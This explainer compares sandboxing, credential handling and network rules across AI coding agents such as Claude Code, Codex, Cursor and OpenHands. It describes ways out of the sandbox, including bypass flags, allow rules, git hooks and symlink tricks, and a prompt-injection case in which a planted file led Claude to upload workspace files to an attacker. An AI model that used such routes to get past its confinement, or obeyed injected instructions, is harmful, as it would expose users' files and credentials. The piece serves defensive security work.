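### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

An agent often needs to use a credential, for example to push a commit, but it rarely needs to know the credential's value. Claude Code can put a placeholder in an environment variable, so that `echo "$GH_TOKEN"` prints the placeholder. When a program sends a request to a permitted server, a proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the traffic and replaces the placeholder with the real token. The user has to name each credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect.

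Claude Code's web version keeps the real Git credential outside the sandbox. Commands inside have only a limited credential, and a proxy checks that a push is going to the right branch before adding the real one. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox protects it from theft but not from misuse. While the agent runs, an injected command can still send the proxy a request for any action the credential permits. Checking the branch name and using a token with narrow permissions limit this misuse.

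### Default settings in four agents

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | no | yes | yes, where the command can run in it | yes, a Docker container |
| Where commands can write | working directory and a temporary folder | workspace and temporary folders | workspace and temporary folders | the container and folders shared as writable |
| What commands can read | nearly the whole computer | nearly the whole computer | most of the computer, except protected files | the container and shared folders |
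| Network | each new domain needs approval | off | limited to permitted destinations | on, as usual for Docker |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox after the user turns it on with `/sandbox`. Commands can then read credential files unless the user blocks them. The sandbox covers macOS, Linux and the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), but not native Windows. A user can test it by asking Claude to run

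```
touch ~/sandbox-probe
```

If the sandbox works and the home directory isn't a permitted folder, the command fails. Claude has to run it, because commands that the user types at Claude Code's own prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

Codex enables its sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes: read-only, writing within the workspace (the default for local work) and full access. According to course slides from UT Austin, software installations fail in the default mode because the network is off. Users who encounter these failures every day have a reason to loosen the settings.

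Cursor's default mode, Auto-review, first checks whether a command is on the user's allowlist and, if so, runs it immediately, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to software documentation. Other commands then run in the sandbox if they can work there, and a model reviews the rest. According to Cursor's own page, a sandboxed command can't write outside approved paths, and a file called `.cursorignore` can hide parts of the workspace from it. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2. In the case of the 300 GB deletion, staff said that Windows had no filesystem sandbox, but they probably meant native Windows.

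Unlike the other three, OpenHands runs its whole agent server inside the boundary. According to its documentation, a user who wants the agent to work directly on a local project has to share the project's folder with the container. If the agent can write to that folder, the project is as exposed as it is in the other products.

### How a command ends up outside

All four products have a mode or setting that removes the protection:

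- Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. This normally needs approval, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions.
- Codex has a full-access mode and a flag, `--yolo`, that turns off both the sandbox and approvals.
- Cursor can run a command outside the sandbox after a review or the user's approval.
- OpenHands runs directly on the user's machine if the user selects its process mode, which OpenHands' *Overview* labels "unsafe, but fast".

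Most of the users who lost their home directories to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 had given Codex full access, and GuardFall found that OpenHands was unprotected once the user turned off its container. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) advises using `--yolo` only where a container already provides isolation.

An allow rule can also remove the sandbox by accident. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. According to a May 2026 version of Cursor's documentation, allowlisted commands run outside the sandbox. The fault that Li found in Codex was related. A user who adds a rule to avoid a prompt may not realise that it also lifts the limits on files and the network.

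Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default if a program the sandbox requires, such as bubblewrap, is missing. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit if it can't start the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox, though the user can still exempt particular commands. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could override a user's choice to disable these retries, so a downloaded repository could turn them back on.

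### Fewer prompts

Both Anthropic and Cursor report that a sandbox reduces interruptions. Anthropic found 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code. At Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. These percentages can't show which sandbox is better, because they measure different things and neither company explains how it got its figure.

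Showing users fewer approval prompts could make the remaining ones more useful. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, which Anthropic links to declining attention. The approval rate alone isn't proof of this, because users may have been right to approve most of the requests.

A sandbox can also slow the agent down. In Cursor's tests, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Results improved after Cursor changed the harness to show which restriction had caused the failure.

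Neither company has published how many harmful commands its sandbox stopped. The nearest evidence is Li's test of harmful uses of permitted programs, in which Codex's sandbox prevented every lasting file change. Model-based checks are less reliable. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's automatic review catches about 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

### Files that a trusted program uses later

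An agent needs write access to the project, so a faulty command can destroy uncommitted work there even inside a sandbox. Frequent commits limit the loss.

Files that a sandboxed command leaves behind can also do damage outside the sandbox. The command may write a script into the project, and a program with full access may run it later. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) covers work on this problem by Pillar Security, which found the OpenCode flaw. The escape depends on a component outside the sandbox that reads what the agent has produced. The code then runs with the user's full permissions, even though the kernel enforces every limit correctly.

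Git hooks are the clearest case, because Git would run a hook saved by a sandboxed command outside the sandbox at the user's next commit. The products block this in different ways:

| Product | What stays read-only |
|---|---|
| Codex | all of `.git`, plus its own settings folders |
| Zed | all of `.git`, and the agent can't request an exception |
| Claude Code | hooks and configuration in `.git`, shell startup files, editor settings and most of its own settings |
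| Cursor | hooks and configuration in `.git`, editor settings and most of its own settings |

Zed blocks writes to the whole `.git` folder, citing the danger from hooks. This is safer than protecting only some of the files, but a commit also writes to `.git`, so an agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect fewer files, so their agents can still commit.

No such list can be complete, because a project's build files and tests are also programs. If an agent edits a test and the user runs the test suite in an ordinary terminal, the edited code runs without a sandbox. The user can review the changes first or run the tests in the sandbox.

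The harness itself can be the trusted program. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a command to run at startup, and Claude Code ran it before asking. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes such files.

### Links that lead out of the workspace

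A symbolic link is a file-system entry that redirects to another path. A malicious repository can contain a link that looks like a project file but points to a file elsewhere on the developer's computer. If the agent edits the link as though it were a project file, it changes the other file instead.

The security company Wiz found this flaw in six coding tools and named it GhostApproval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the approval prompts often showed the harmless name. Claude Code identified the link's target as its own settings file in its reasoning, but the prompt showed only an edit to the project's `settings.json`. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the user could accept or reject it. In tests on Windsurf and Google's Antigravity, Wiz used such links to install an attacker's login key.

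Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. That argument is weak if the prompt named the wrong file, since the user approved an edit to a different file. Claude Code has nevertheless resolved such links since version 2.1.173. Wiz found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

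A kernel sandbox should stop a shell command from writing through such a link, because the kernel checks the file the link points to. But the agent's editing tool may run outside that sandbox, as Claude Code's does, and then the harness has to make the check itself. Anthropic advises resolving the link first and then testing whether the resulting path is permitted.

Other parts of an agent also run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, local MCP servers have the user's full access, and Docker warns that they run outside its virtual machines too. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar boundary to put them under the same limits.

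### Services that the network rules permit

Network rules usually name domains, but a single domain can offer many services. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its rules allowed `api.anthropic.com`. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the traffic through because it was going to an allowed domain.

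Anthropic now routes this traffic through a second proxy, which rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own token. The company suggests assuming that a command can use everything a permitted domain offers. Allowing `github.com`, for example, lets a command download a package but may also let it publish a secret.

Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name that a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach another one behind it. OpenAI likewise says that Codex's check of the address a domain name points to reduces one kind of deception but doesn't eliminate it.

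Permission to use a local service can be just as broad. A command can use Docker's control socket to start a container with access to the host's files, so Anthropic equates this permission with access to the whole host. The sandbox also doesn't restrict commands run on a remote server. If the network rules allow `ssh`, a remote command runs with all the rights of the account on that server.

### CI runners with secrets

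A mistaken deletion on a CI runner does little harm, because the machine is temporary. The danger comes from the runner's credentials, such as access tokens. OpenHands suggests its process mode for some CI environments, which is reasonable if the only concern is damage to files, but this mode leaves the credentials within the agent's reach.

A container doesn't protect secrets from commands running in the same container. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. Network rules offer limited protection. For example, a job that labels GitHub issues must be able to contact GitHub, and an attacker can read anything the agent posts publicly there.

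A safer design gives the agent's job no secrets except the key for its model, and keeps that key out of the environment of the commands the agent runs. Claude Code has a setting that removes credentials from every process it starts. A separate job without an agent can then check the agent's output, for example that it consists only of labels from a fixed list, and use the token to apply it.
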